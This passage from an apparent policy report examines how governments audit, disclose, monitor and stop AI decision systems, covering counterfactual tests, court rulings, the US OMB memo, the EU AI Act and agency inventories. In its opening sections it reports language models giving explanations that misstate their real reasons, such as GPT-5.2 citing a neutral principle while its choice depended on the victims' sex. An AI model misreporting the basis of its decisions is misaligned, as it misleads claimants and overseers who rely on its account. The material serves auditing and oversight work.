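If the predictors are right 70% of the time without an explanation and 79% with one, they have gained 9 of a possible 30 percentage points, for a score of 30%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%, so every model's explanations helped. But most of this help did not depend on any special knowledge the model had of itself. When the researchers substituted an explanation from an unrelated model that had given the same answer, the score fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points.

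Some explanations misled the predictors. Depending on the model, about 5% to 15% of explanations were followed by a wrong prediction from all five predictors. For the larger models, the figure was around 7%. If that 7% rate carried over to decision letters, an agency that sent 1,000 a week would mislead about 70 people a week about how it would treat a similar case. In a test of moral dilemmas, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to continue and cited a principle of not taking active measures, which suggested that sex played no part in the choice. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve.

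This example was not typical. In a task about predicting incomes, changing a person's education or occupation made misleading explanations more common, but changing their sex, race or age did not. Mayne and colleagues infer that the models mostly had trouble describing how they used the relevant facts, and were not hiding a prejudice. That is reassuring, but a claimant who receives a wrong explanation is still misled.

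Telling a model to explain itself may change its decision, according to *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026). An agency that starts asking for reasons when each decision is made has therefore altered its system and needs to measure the system's accuracy again. If the agency asks only after someone complains, it gets an explanation that played no part in the decision.

### People also misreport their reasons

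The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected evidence of this in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one study, shoppers examined four pairs of nylon stockings and chose the best. Although the pairs were identical, 40% of the shoppers chose the one furthest to the right and only 12% the one furthest to the left. Nobody gave position as a reason. When the researchers suggested it, nearly everyone denied it, whereas Mehta's models nearly always answered yes.

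In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. In some rounds the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked why the person had chosen it. Participants detected only about a quarter of these swaps. When they missed a swap, they often explained a choice they had never made, sometimes by praising a feature, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had. The researchers called this choice blindness.

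Neither study tested officials, and the error rates probably do not carry over to them. A caseworker who refuses a claim works from documents and may have to defend the refusal, whereas a preference for one pair of stockings has no consequences. The studies show that a sincere witness can be wrong about their own motives, so officials' explanations need checking as much as a language model's do. An investigator can also check software by having it make the decision again, which no hearing can provide.

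### Rerunning files with one fact changed

*Digital Gatekeepers* (2025) shows why such a check is useful. The researchers had language models choose between would-be immigrants with different characteristics. The models' explanations emphasised that gender should not influence such decisions, but their choices slightly favoured women, as human choices did. For most countries of origin, the researchers found no statistically significant effect.

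Suppose that an immigration agency uses an AI system to recommend approval or refusal, and an auditor suspects that it treats one nationality worse. The auditor takes 1,000 old files from applicants of nationality X and runs them through the system. Then the auditor changes the nationality to Y, leaves everything else alone and runs them again. The invented results are:

| | Approved as Y | Refused as Y |
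|---|---|---|
| Approved as X | 600 | 40 |
| Refused as X | 5 | 355 |

Approvals fall from 640 to 605, or by 3.5 percentage points. The auditor looks at the 45 files whose result changed, because the other 955 give no evidence about the direction of any bias. If nationality made no difference, each of the 45 would be equally likely to change in either direction. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 40 to 5 would then be less than one in ten million.

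Statisticians call this McNemar's test. A common version squares the difference between the two numbers and divides by their sum, which here gives 35² ÷ 45, or about 27. A result above 3.84 would happen by chance less than 5% of the time. An auditor who tests 20 facts should expect about one to pass that threshold by luck, and so needs a stricter threshold. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) applied McNemar's test with such a correction to language models that judged job, loan and university applications, including 2,500 artificial loan files. The researchers found some facts that shifted the decisions but never appeared in the models' written reasoning.

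#### What the 45 changed files prove

The result proves that the nationality entry affects this version of the system's recommendations on files like these, but not that any recommendation was wrong. The 40 applicants may have deserved approval, or the system may have been too lenient when their nationality was entered as X, and someone has to read the files to find out. Nationality can also be a lawful consideration, for example where a treaty exempts some citizens from a requirement.

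If the system follows fixed rules, each of the 45 changes is due to nationality. A language model might have changed some of its answers anyway, as DeepSeek's model did with the close calls described earlier. The auditor should therefore run the unaltered files twice. If about ten answers change, roughly five in each direction, then about five of the 40 refusals are probably noise too. The overall finding still holds, but no applicant can yet be sure that their refusal is among the 35 due to nationality. To find out, the auditor can run each of the 40 files 20 times as X and 20 times as Y. An applicant whose file is approved 19 times as X and twice as Y has a strong personal case.

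*The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) used 20 repetitions in this way to test whether emotional stories change language models' decisions. It added these stories to immigration cases that were each decided by a clear rule, such as whether an asylum seeker had applied within 365 days. Over 9,449 runs with eight models, outcomes shifted by 0.8%, and six of the models did not shift at all. Those are good results for cases that only require comparing a number in the file with a limit in the rule. Cases that call for judgement are a harder test, and the precedent study showed how easily other material can change a model's answers in such cases.

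#### What the test misses

A system can disadvantage a nationality without using the nationality entry. Suppose that many Y citizens live in a few districts and the system marks down applicants with those postcodes. The auditor's altered files keep their original postcodes, so the test finds no effect, even though real applicants from Y still do worse. Postcode is then a proxy, a fact that stands in for another. First language, place of birth and type of employer can also be proxies. The auditor could change them along with the nationality, but would then not know which fact mattered, and some of them may be relevant to the decision. A finding of no effect therefore applies only to the entry that the auditor changed.

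Changing one entry can also create an impossible file. If a tester changes an applicant's citizenship from X to Y but leaves the passport from X, the system may refuse the application because the papers do not match. Mayne and colleagues avoided this by comparing descriptions of real people who differed in only one or two features. An agency with a large archive could do the same, although it might not find a close match for every file.

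#### Why an official cannot take the same test

An official who gets the same file twice, with a different nationality the second time, will probably remember it, notice the change and guess the purpose. Researchers therefore send matched applications to many different people. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers about 5,000 fictitious job applications. Those with white-sounding names drew about 50% more calls than those with Black-sounding names. This is strong evidence about employers as a group, but it cannot show that a particular employer would have called a particular applicant under a different name.

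A language model has no memory of earlier runs, but it could compare two versions of a file if it received them together. *LLMs on Trial* (2025) tested models on slightly altered court files and prevented such comparisons by sending each version as a separate query.

#### Using the result in an appeal

Altered cases can also give one person an explanation, in the form "if this fact had been different, the decision would have been different." *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) argues that some of these statements are enough to demand that an organisation revoke its decision, for example "if you had been white, you would have been offered an interview." Others need more support, and the paper discusses the example of Behm, a job applicant with a mental illness who did badly in an employer's personality test. Even if a higher score would have got him the job,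 to show discrimination he would still have to establish that the illness lowered his score and that it had little or no bearing on the work.

Many such statements are true of any one decision, and somebody has to choose which to send. Ana's agency could truthfully tell her either that she would have received the benefit if she had earned less, or that she would have received it if her employer paid her monthly. Only the second explanation reveals the fault in the rule.

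### What courts have made agencies and companies disclose

An altered-case test requires access to the system, which claimants rarely have. Courts have disagreed about what claimants may see instead.

Houston's school district used scores to decide which teachers to dismiss. A statistical model, not a machine-learning system, produced the scores by estimating how much each teacher had added to pupils' test results. The software company SAS ran the model and treated its code as a trade secret, so neither the teachers nor the district could check a score. The district also told teachers that correcting one score would mean repeating the analysis for the whole district, which would be expensive and might change other teachers' scores. In May 2017 a federal judge let the teachers' claim that this denied them a fair procedure go to trial. The judge said that if secret scores made a fair procedure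 impossible, the remedy was for the district to abandon the policy, and did not propose that SAS reveal its code. The district settled that October and agreed not to dismiss teachers on the basis of scores they could not verify, but the teachers never learned how the model had scored them.

The EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025) that people have a right to an explanation of automated decisions. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract that cost about €10 a month, after an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet. The EU's data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The court held that the company must explain which of the customer's data it used and how, in a form that the customer can understand. A complex formula does not meet this requirement, but it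 may be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have led to a different result, which an altered-case test measures. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to a regulator or court, which weighs the two sides' interests.

The case concerned a private company, but the same law covers most public bodies. Its weakness is that the organisation can choose which difference to report, as Ana's agency could. Claimants cannot tell from the letter alone whether the chosen example was fair, although a regulator with the full information can check.

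Spain's Supreme Court went furthest, in a September 2025 judgment about BOSCO, a program the government uses to decide who qualifies for a discount on electricity bills. BOSCO applies fixed rules and contains no machine learning. Civio, a Spanish organisation that campaigns for open government, asked for the source code in 2018 after finding that the program turned away some people entitled to the discount. Lower courts refused, partly on grounds of intellectual property and security. The Supreme Court overruled them and ordered the government to provide access, reasoning that citizens must be able to check programs that determine their rights. In 2020, a Dutch court had objected to the state's refusal to reveal how SyRI, a system for detecting welfare fraud, worked.

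Source code is most useful for a program like BOSCO. A programmer who knows the law can read the conditions one by one, find any that misstate it, and work out which applicants are affected. The programmer could discover, without waiting for an appeal, that the rule in Ana's case counts wages by calendar month. The code of a trained model mainly shows how the computer combines the inputs with millions or billions of learned weights, and no reader can tell from the weights whether the model treats Y citizens worse. For such a model, an order to let an independent expert run altered cases would be more useful than an order to publish the code.

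### Records that agencies need not keep

A court can order disclosure only of material that still exists. *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* (Will, 2026) reports on a memo issued in August 2026 by the US National Archives, which regulates record-keeping by federal agencies. Under the memo, using AI does not in itself create a federal record. Agencies should keep material produced with AI if they rely on it in making decisions, use it for official business, circulate it or add it to an agency system. They need not keep what an employee produces for "personal convenience", such as private meeting notes or the results of queries that the employee did not use. By this standard, the ChatGPT answers that DOGE adopted when it ended the humanities grants would be records.

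The exemption makes sense for trivial uses, since an archive of every reworded email would help nobody. It is harder to apply to a caseworker who asks a chatbot about a claim, reads the answer and then decides without citing it. The caseworker may believe that the answer had no influence, just as the shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's study believed that the position of the stockings had not affected their choice. If the agency then deletes the exchange, an appeals official cannot check whether the answer influenced the decision.

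Will reported that agencies must keep algorithms, models and code that they wrote or commissioned, but need not keep commercial software, including ChatGPT and Gemini, that they have not significantly modified. The exemption is understandable, because an agency cannot store a model that its supplier never hands over. But an agency can follow the guidance, save every prompt and answer, and still be unable to rerun a disputed case once the supplier has withdrawn the version it used. Laws that require agencies to keep logs do not solve this, because a log contains only what the model returned, not what it would have returned for a different applicant. An agency that wants to be able to run altered-case tests needs a contract that obliges the supplier to keep each version available until the time for appeals has passed.

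## Rules for monitoring and stopping AI systems, and how far agencies comply

Canada's federal government already imposes such a condition. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's 2019 *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a department that licenses commercial software for its decisions must obtain and keep every released version. The government also keeps the right to test those versions, or have outsiders test them, for an audit, an investigation or a court case. The directive covers any system that makes a decision about a client or helps an official to make one, even if the system only follows fixed rules, so it would cover the rule that refused Ana's claim. Before launch, the department publishes an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which places the system on one of four levels. At levels III and IV a person must make the final decision, and a level IV system also needs approval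 from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers. After launch, the department must check the system's outcomes on a schedule. The assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme is normally responsible for meeting these requirements. These were the directive's terms before June 2025, when the government amended it to strengthen senior officials' accountability and the rules on testing and monitoring, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*.

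### The US rule

The main US rule is a memorandum known as M-25-21. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how federal agencies spend money and manage themselves, issued it on 3 April 2025 under the name of its director, Russell Vought. Vought (2025), in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, told agencies to adopt AI faster and to put safeguards on the uses that could do serious harm. The memo replaced one from the Biden administration, M-24-10, but kept its basic design: a test for risky uses, a list of uses presumed to be risky, minimum safeguards, and a date for stopping any use without them. The news site FedScoop compares the two in FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’*

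#### Which uses are high-impact

A use is high-impact if the system's output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Examples include effects on people's privacy, health, and access to jobs, housing, credit and government services. Human sign-off does not by itself take a use out of this category. The memo also lists 15 kinds of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact, such as deciding benefit claims, detecting benefit fraud, assessing the risk posed by asylum seekers, and hiring or dismissing federal staff. An agency can rebut the presumption in writing but must publish a summary of its reasons.

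Agencies have a lot of room to interpret "principal basis". If Ana's welfare agency were a US federal one, opening a review of her claim would be an action with a significant effect on her, and the model's score was the reason for it. The agency might still argue that the model was not a principal basis for anything, because a member of staff decided the claim. The tool that summarised her telephone interview is harder to classify. Its output is a principal basis for the decision if the caseworker decides from the summary, but probably not if the caseworker reads the whole transcript. The classification therefore depends on how staff work, which can change after the agency has made it. Even a general-purpose chatbot can become a principal basis, as ChatGPT did when DOGE ended the humanities grants.

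Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, has suggested asking instead whether the AI system is part of the decision-making process. Friedler told FedScoop that this would be much easier to answer (FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*). The rules would then cover many more systems, and agencies would have to do more paperwork for tools that rarely change an outcome. But officials would be more likely to agree on whether a given tool is covered.

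The memo's definition of AI includes trained models, however simple, but excludes systems that follow only rules written by people. The memo's duties would therefore not apply to the rule that counted Ana's wages by calendar month, even though it was the part of the process that refused her claim.

#### The seven minimum practices

Agencies must follow seven practices for each high-impact use. Two come before launch: testing the system under realistic conditions and writing an impact assessment. An agency without access to a supplier's underlying model can test the system by sending it cases and examining the answers. The assessment must compare the system's expected benefits with the agency's existing process, describe the data, estimate the costs and set dates for reassessment. An agency reviewer who did not help develop the system comments on the assessment, and then an official signs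 it to accept the risk.

The other five practices are to monitor the system, train the staff who operate it, arrange suitable human oversight, give the people affected a timely human review and a chance to appeal, and collect feedback from users and the public. Several of these are qualified. For example, agencies need a fail-safe only "when practicable" and must offer appeals only "when appropriate".

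The official who signs is the kind of named person Albania never designated for Diella's decisions. Vought asked agencies to assign the task to trained officials at the lowest appropriate level, ideally people already accountable for the programme's results. The memo does not expressly give the signing official the power to switch the system off.

#### What monitoring must detect, and when agencies must stop

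Agencies must design their monitoring to detect unforeseen circumstances, changes to the AI system after launch (such as a supplier's new model version), and changes to its data or the context in which staff use it (such as a new benefit rule). The requirement therefore covers the main causes of drift. Where feasible, agencies must test the system and have people review it periodically, looking for harm to its performance or security and for possible breaches of privacy and civil rights law.

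Vought did not specify how often agencies should monitor their systems, what to measure or what error rate would be too high. An agency that checks 50 files a year and one that checks 500 a week could both report that they monitor their systems, although only the second would have much chance of noticing a gradual fall in accuracy. Some flexibility is reasonable in a rule that covers both medical devices and hiring software, but the memo does not require agencies to set their own error threshold in advance. An agency without one can always accept the latest result.

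By 3 April 2026, agencies had to document the seven practices for every high-impact use and "safely discontinue" any use that did not comply. Only the AI functionality has to be discontinued, so an agency can keep its claims database running without the model that scores the claims. Agencies must also have a plan to stop using a high-impact system that is not performing at an appropriate level, and must stop using it if they cannot properly reduce the risks.

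The first duty is much easier to enforce, because OMB can ask for the documents and check that they exist. Under the second, each agency decides what level of performance is appropriate. An agency can therefore keep running an inaccurate system with complete paperwork until it decides that the performance is too low. It must stop a system that lacks an impact assessment, even if the system is accurate.

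#### Pilots and waivers

Pilots are exempt from the seven minimum practices on four conditions. The pilot must be limited in scale and duration. The agency's chief AI officer must certify it and keep a central record of it. When possible, people who may interact with the system should be able to opt in or out, with enough notice to make an informed choice. The agency must also still apply the minimum practices where practicable. The memo sets no maximum number of people or months, so the exemption can cover an early launch as well as a careful experiment.

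The chief AI officer can also waive a practice for a particular system after finding in writing that compliance would increase the overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must confirm each waiver every year and cannot delegate the task. The agency must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary of the reasons.

The same officer also has to promote AI throughout the agency. This puts one well-informed person in charge of both jobs, but an officer whose success depends on adoption has a reason to approve doubtful pilots. OMB, which checks compliance, is also pressing agencies to move faster. The memo sets no penalty for an agency that keeps a non-compliant system running. It also states that it creates no rights for the public, so Ana could not rely on the memo alone to sue an agency that skipped a practice. In Bovens's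 terms, OMB is a forum that can demand an explanation, but it is unclear what happens if the explanation is bad.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act divides responsibilities among the agency that uses a system, the supplier and national regulators. Its strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, including many that public bodies use to decide on benefits, assess asylum claims or support police work. Like the US memo, the Act is aimed at systems that infer how to produce their outputs, so a fixed rule like the one in Ana's case would probably fall outside it.

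*Article 26*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, sets out the agency's duties. The agency must monitor a high-risk system according to the supplier's instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. It must tell people when such a system makes, or helps to make, decisions about them. If the agency has reason to think the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff use it as instructed, it must inform the supplier and the regulator and suspend use. A public body may not use a high-risk system that is missing from the EU's database.

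The duty to suspend is better targeted than the American duty to discontinue because it depends on the danger, regardless of whether the paperwork is in order. The agency must act once it has reason for concern, without waiting for proof. However, the duty still relies on the agency noticing the danger and being willing to report itself.

Agencies must keep the automatic system logs under their control for at least six months. That may be enough for a prompt appeal like Ana's, but it is too short for many benefit disputes, because an agency may demand repayment years after a payment and the claimant would then need the old records. Other EU or national laws can set a different period.

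#### Suppliers and regulators

The European Commission's published text of *Article 72* requires suppliers to collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its lifetime. Agencies hold some of the most useful data. For example, a supplier may know that its model recommended 1,000 refusals last month, but it will not know that a tribunal later reversed 200 of them unless the agency tells it. The article lets suppliers use data from agencies, but exempts sensitive operational data held by police forces.

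If a supplier has reason to believe its system breaks the rules, Article 20 requires it to correct the system or else withdraw, disable or recall it. Suppliers must also report serious incidents. The guide *Article 73 reporting of serious incidents* gives them two days in urgent cases, such as those with widespread impact, and ten days if someone has died. The first report can be incomplete. The supplier must then investigate and correct the problem, without changing the system in ways that could interfere with the inquiry. This restriction is valuable because a hurried repair could destroy the only version of the model on which an investigator could run altered cases.

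A regulator can intervene if the agency and the supplier do not. *Article 79*, also in the European Commission's edition, requires the regulator to evaluate a system when it has sufficient reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. If it finds a breach, it must order the responsible company or body to correct the system, withdraw it from the market or recall it within at most 15 working days. If the company or body does not do so, the regulator must itself prohibit or restrict the system and inform the European Commission and the other member states. The measure stands if none of them objects within three months.

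Unlike the US memo, the EU rules give a body outside the agency the power to remove the system. Financial penalties are less certain, because each member state decides how far its regulators can fine public bodies.

#### The postponed dates

Most of this is not yet in force. The duties for high-risk systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for the uses that matter most in public administration. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them, and the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* dates the amendment's entry into force to 27 July, less than a week before the deadline. The new dates are:

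| High-risk systems | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, including benefits, policing and migration | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems intended for public bodies and already on the market or in use when the rules take effect, if their design does not change significantly | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

Parliament and the Council explained that the technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up regulators. This excuse is partly sound, because a supplier cannot easily prove compliance with a standard that does not exist, and a report to a regulator is of little use if the country has not appointed one. But an agency can keep logs, or suspend a system it has reason to think is dangerous, without a European standard.

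The postponement covers only the three sections of the Act that classify high-risk systems and set out the main duties of agencies and suppliers. The articles on supplier monitoring and withdrawal orders kept their original date. In practice they have little effect for now, because suppliers only have to monitor systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and a regulator following Article 79 has to find a breach of a rule that already applies. The European Commission's guidance on suppliers' monitoring plans is due by 2 September 2027, three months before the first of the new dates.

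The transition also gives agencies a reason to avoid redesigning old systems. An old system can run until August 2030 without meeting the new requirements, unless its design changes significantly after the rules take effect. An agency that discovers a serious fault in 2028 may therefore prefer a small patch to a proper redesign. The exemption also covers some new purchases, because a supplier that lawfully sold one unit of a system before the cut-off can keep selling the same model under the old terms, although systems for public bodies must still comply by 2030.

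In the meantime, people in the EU have to rely on other legal protections, such as the right to have automated decisions explained, which the Court of Justice upheld in the Dun & Bradstreet case.

### What US agencies did by the April 2026 deadline

The American deadline has passed, and there is a public record because agencies have to list their AI systems in inventories every year. FedScoop reported that OMB's tally of the 2025 inventories contains about 3,600 uses, nearly 70% more than the year before, and that agencies classed 12% of them as high-impact. It also asked 28 agencies how they had met the deadline and published the answers in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

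The Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs a large hospital system, had the most to do. It filled in all nine compliance fields for each of its 90 deployed high-impact uses, which include tools that help review the results of colonoscopies and breast examinations. It also took four other high-impact uses out of deployment, either retiring them or moving them back to an earlier stage, which made them exempt. This is the clearest sign that the deadline affected what an agency was running, though the record does not show whether the four tools worked badly or only lacked documents.

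The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued any use that did not meet the standards. Its new inventory lists one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information from documents. Because the previous inventory did not include risk levels, outsiders cannot tell whether the department stopped any high-impact uses, or which ones.

Some spokespeople's statements did not match their agencies' inventories. NASA's spokesperson said that its only high-impact use had the proper safeguards, but according to the inventory NASA was still developing the monitoring and had not completed the independent review. The State Department said it had decommissioned nothing, but one of its high-impact uses had gone from "pilot" to "retired" since the start of the year. Its other two high-impact uses had no information about how people could appeal.

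#### Changing the label

The Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reduced their obligations by reclassifying systems. Energy removed the high-impact label from two Microsoft Copilot tools at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and the EPA did the same for a records management system. These decisions may well be right, since staff can use an office assistant without basing any decision about a person's rights on it. When the EPA posted its new inventory, after the deadline had passed, its one remaining deployed high-impact use still did not meet all the requirements. On a strict reading of the memo, the agency should have stopped that use.

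Waivers were rare. FedScoop reported one at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where the Department of Energy had waived the independent review for a tool that searches documents for lessons from past work. The department did not class the tool as high-impact, so it did not need a waiver. One explanation for the rarity is that reclassifying a system is easier. A system with a waiver must still follow the other practices, and the waiver must be confirmed every year, but none of the seven practices applies to a system that loses its high-impact label.

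The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice and Homeland Security had posted no updated inventories and did not answer FedScoop's questions. A partial government shutdown had limited Homeland Security's work for more than 50 days. But the agencies had a year's notice, and Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, pointed out that they had been working on similar requirements since March 2024.

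#### Why the high-impact shares differ so much

Veterans Affairs classed 59% of its listed AI uses as high-impact, the Justice Department 36% and Homeland Security 23%. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) classed fewer than 1% (two of nearly 450), and neither was in operation yet. NASA classed one of its 425 uses as high-impact.

Some of this reflects the agencies' work. NASA, for example, said most of its AI was still in research. HHS is harder to explain, because the definition of high-impact includes effects on human health and safety. In 2024, under the Biden rules, HHS put four uses in the riskier categories, but none of them is now labeled high-impact. One of the four, made by the software company Palantir, extracts details from notices about children whom border officials have separated from their parents. HHS says the tool only picks out data and checks that the notices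 are complete, so its output is not a principal basis for any decision.

That is a fair description of the software, but it leaves out what staff do with the results. If the tool wrongly marks a notice as complete, staff may not ask for the missing information about a parent. A second system organises reports of concern about children who have left the department's care. According to the 2024 entry for a very similar tool, that tool would recommend which reports to handle first, but the new entry omits prioritisation. Removing that function would remove much of the risk, but HHS may only have shortened the description, which would leave the risk unchanged.

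Agencies across the government listed 110 AI uses that were presumed high-impact but that they determined were not, about one for every four that kept the label. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, found that many agencies gave the same reason, that the output was not a principal basis for a decision. Some of those determinations are surely correct, but an outsider can't tell which without knowing how staff use each system.

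### Homeland Security's July update

Homeland Security posted its new AI inventory in July 2026, three months late. The inventory lists more than 50 high-impact uses at various stages. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* compared the new entries with those from January.

The most significant removal was "Hurricane Score", a predictive model that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had used since February 2019. It rated people living in the community during their immigration cases from one to five, with higher scores indicating a higher predicted risk of absconding. The department listed it as retired. Wirtschafter guessed that the model had not helped officers as intended, but the inventory does not include enough information to confirm this. It also does not show whether high scores changed how ICE treated people, or whether another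 tool has replaced the model.

ICE also retired a tool for screening job applicants' CVs, which it had deployed only in January. The Coast Guard retired a system for spotting people in distress in the water. The previous inventory had listed this system as a pilot, although it had been operational since September 2024.

ICE's licence-plate tool became operational in September 2025, but the July inventory lists it as a pilot again. ICE gave no reason and deleted the entries about safeguards, which had all previously read "in progress". Pilots are exempt from the minimum practices, so ICE no longer had to finish that work. The change would be legitimate if ICE had also restricted the tool to a small trial with an end date and its chief AI officer had certified it, but the inventory contains no evidence of such a restriction.

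Customs and Border Protection downgraded an identity-checking tool for travellers to "presumed high-impact but determined not" and erased the safeguard information it had already published. Tom Bowman, also of the Center for Democracy & Technology, called this perhaps the most troubling entry. An agency that lowers its risk rating for a system should be able to leave the earlier assessment in place so that readers can judge the new decision. The department did explain another downgrade, of a visa database that uses facial recognition, saying the tool served as an advanced search function and was not a principal basis for decisions.

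Some changes improved the record. The Transportation Security Administration reclassified a screening tool called Answer Engine as high-impact and described its safeguards, although it marked the appeal process as not applicable. ICE gave a fuller account of a translation service for immigration interviews, including the supplier and the risks. According to the new entry, ICE had been using the service since June 2025, although the January inventory had listed it as not yet deployed.

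### What an inventory cannot show

About 9% of the 3,600 uses in the 2025 inventories, or a little over 320, were retired. A use can be retired before it is fully deployed, since agencies list uses from the planning stage onwards, and most of the 2025 entries were still in development or pilots. The State Department's retired use came from a pilot, and one of Homeland Security's was a programming tool that the January inventory had listed as not yet deployed. An agency may also retire a system because a contract ended or a better product became available, so the total doesn't show how many systems agencies stopped because they failed.

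The number of AI uses that agencies report can change even if their actual use does not. NASA's count rose from 18 to 425 in a year, which its spokesperson attributed to more comprehensive reporting, including research projects that it had previously left out. Homeland Security deleted its listing for AskTSA, an assistant that sorted travellers' questions for staff, without saying whether it still used the tool. The count excludes the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, as well as systems that only follow fixed rules, which do not qualify as AI.

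An agency that reports "monitoring: in place" has disclosed that somebody is responsible for checking the system, but not how many cases that person checks, what the error rate is or whether it has risen. Inventories also don't record how many people a system affected or how many won their appeals. The public can learn this only if agencies publish more than the rules require or outsiders investigate.

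### What outside auditors found

In *Agencies Have Begun Implementation but Need to Complete Key Requirements* (2023), the GAO reviewed the AI inventories of 20 US agencies, which then listed about 1,200 uses. Only five agencies had provided comprehensive information about every use. The other inventories had gaps or errors, and some included systems that were not AI. Agencies have had more practice since then, and OMB has clarified the instructions, but the 2026 changes at Homeland Security suggest that accuracy is still a problem.

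For *An Audit of 9 Algorithms Used by the Dutch Government* (2022), the Netherlands Court of Audit checked nine systems, ranging from simple decision rules to trained models, against basic requirements for governance, privacy, data and security. Six of the nine failed. The police, for example, had not checked for bias in a system that predicted where and when crimes were likely. Nine systems are too few to estimate the failure rate across the whole government, but the audit shows that even a well-resourced public body can regularly use a system without doing a basic check on it.

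The court's second study, *Focus on AI in Central Government* (2024), was broader but less detailed. It surveyed 70 public organisations, which reported 433 AI systems. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems in use, and only about 5% of the 433 were in the government's public register of algorithms. These figures are self-reported, so they may omit systems that the organisations forgot or did not recognise as AI.

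Australia's national auditor found a similar gap between policy and practice at a single agency. *Governance of Artificial Intelligence at the Australian Taxation Office* (2025) rated the tax office's arrangements only "partly effective". The office had an ethics policy for its use of data, but it had not completed the required assessments for 74% of the AI models it was using. Without these assessments, the office could not show that it had considered whether the models treat taxpayers badly, though their absence does not prove that the models do. Under the American rule, an agency would have to stop using a high-impact system that lacked a required assessment.

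The Dutch audit of 2022 also found that the National Office for Identity Data had no means of verifying for itself that its software correctly judged whether passport photographs were good enough. A supplier developed and maintained the software. An inventory could have listed the software's purpose, supplier and launch date correctly without revealing this problem.

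## Measuring how well a system works once it is in use

The Dutch identity office could have checked its supplier's software without seeing any code by having trained staff judge a random sample of passport photographs and counting how often the software disagreed with them. Agencies can check benefit decisions or a chatbot's answers in the same way. Appeals, complaints and staff overrides are easier to count, but they leave out people who suffer from an error and never report it.

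No accepted standard exists for monitoring AI systems in use. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports what officials and outside experts told NIST, the US standards institute, at three workshops in 2025, and reviews 87 papers. Workshop participants said it was often unclear what to monitor, and some asked whether anyone had established a baseline to compare against. The paper sorts monitoring into six kinds, including security, the reliability of the computers and effects on society. For a system that decides claims, the most basic question is whether it still decides them correctly.

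### Errors that nobody appeals

Suppose that an AI system decides 100,000 claims a year and wrongly refuses 2,000 of them. If one in ten of the wrongly refused claimants appeals, and all of them win, the agency learns of 200 errors. Judging by appeals alone, it would put the error rate at 0.2%, when the true rate is 2%. The other 1,800 people go without the money, and the agency can't tell from its files that they were wrongly refused.

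Appeals are also a poor guide to whether a system is getting better or worse. If the agency rewrites its refusal letter and fewer people realise they can appeal, the share who do might fall from one in 10 to one in 20. Successful appeals would then fall from 200 to 100, even though the system was making as many mistakes as before. The success rate of appeals doesn't measure the error rate either. If 400 people appeal and 200 win, half of the appeals succeed, but this doesn't mean that half of the system's decisions were wrong.

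To estimate the true rate of wrongful refusals, the agency can randomly select 1,000 of the 100,000 decisions and have staff decide each case again without seeing the system's result. Because the selection is random, the estimate doesn't depend on who appealed. If staff find about 20 wrongful refusals, the agency can estimate that it wrongly refused about 2,000 people over the year, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1,100 to 2,900. The review will also find wrongful approvals, which appeals rarely reveal because few people challenge a payment in their favour.

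*Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Wisconsin's unemployment agency worked with Google on a trained model to clear a backlog of claims during the pandemic. The model could release a claim the agency had put on hold or leave it for staff, and a wrong release would usually benefit the claimant. An official later said that the model "made no mistakes". A state audit found that the agency had tested it only at the start. Over six months of use, the projected weekly error rate ranged from 5.5% to 26.8%. The agency rejected a recommendation to keep testing, apparently because it confused testing with retraining, which it thought necessary only after something like a change in the law. Testing does not change the model, and it is how an agency would find out that the model needs retraining.

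Random re-decision also misses some errors. Staff who re-decide Ana's claim from the summary of her telephone interview will repeat the mistake, because the summary leaves out how her employer pays her. They need the original evidence, and may sometimes have to phone the claimant. Appeals are better in this respect because claimants bring facts that the file lacks. Neither method reaches people who never applied because a chatbot wrongly told them they earned too much.

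The staff who re-decide cases also make mistakes. If they catch every real error but wrongly reverse 1% of the correct decisions, a true error rate of 2% will be measured as almost 3%. The agency can reduce these errors by sending each disagreement to a second person, who sees both answers but not which one came from the system.

### How many cases to re-decide

Say the error rate has been 2% and the agency wants to know if it rises to 3%. The number of cases that staff must re-decide is approximately:

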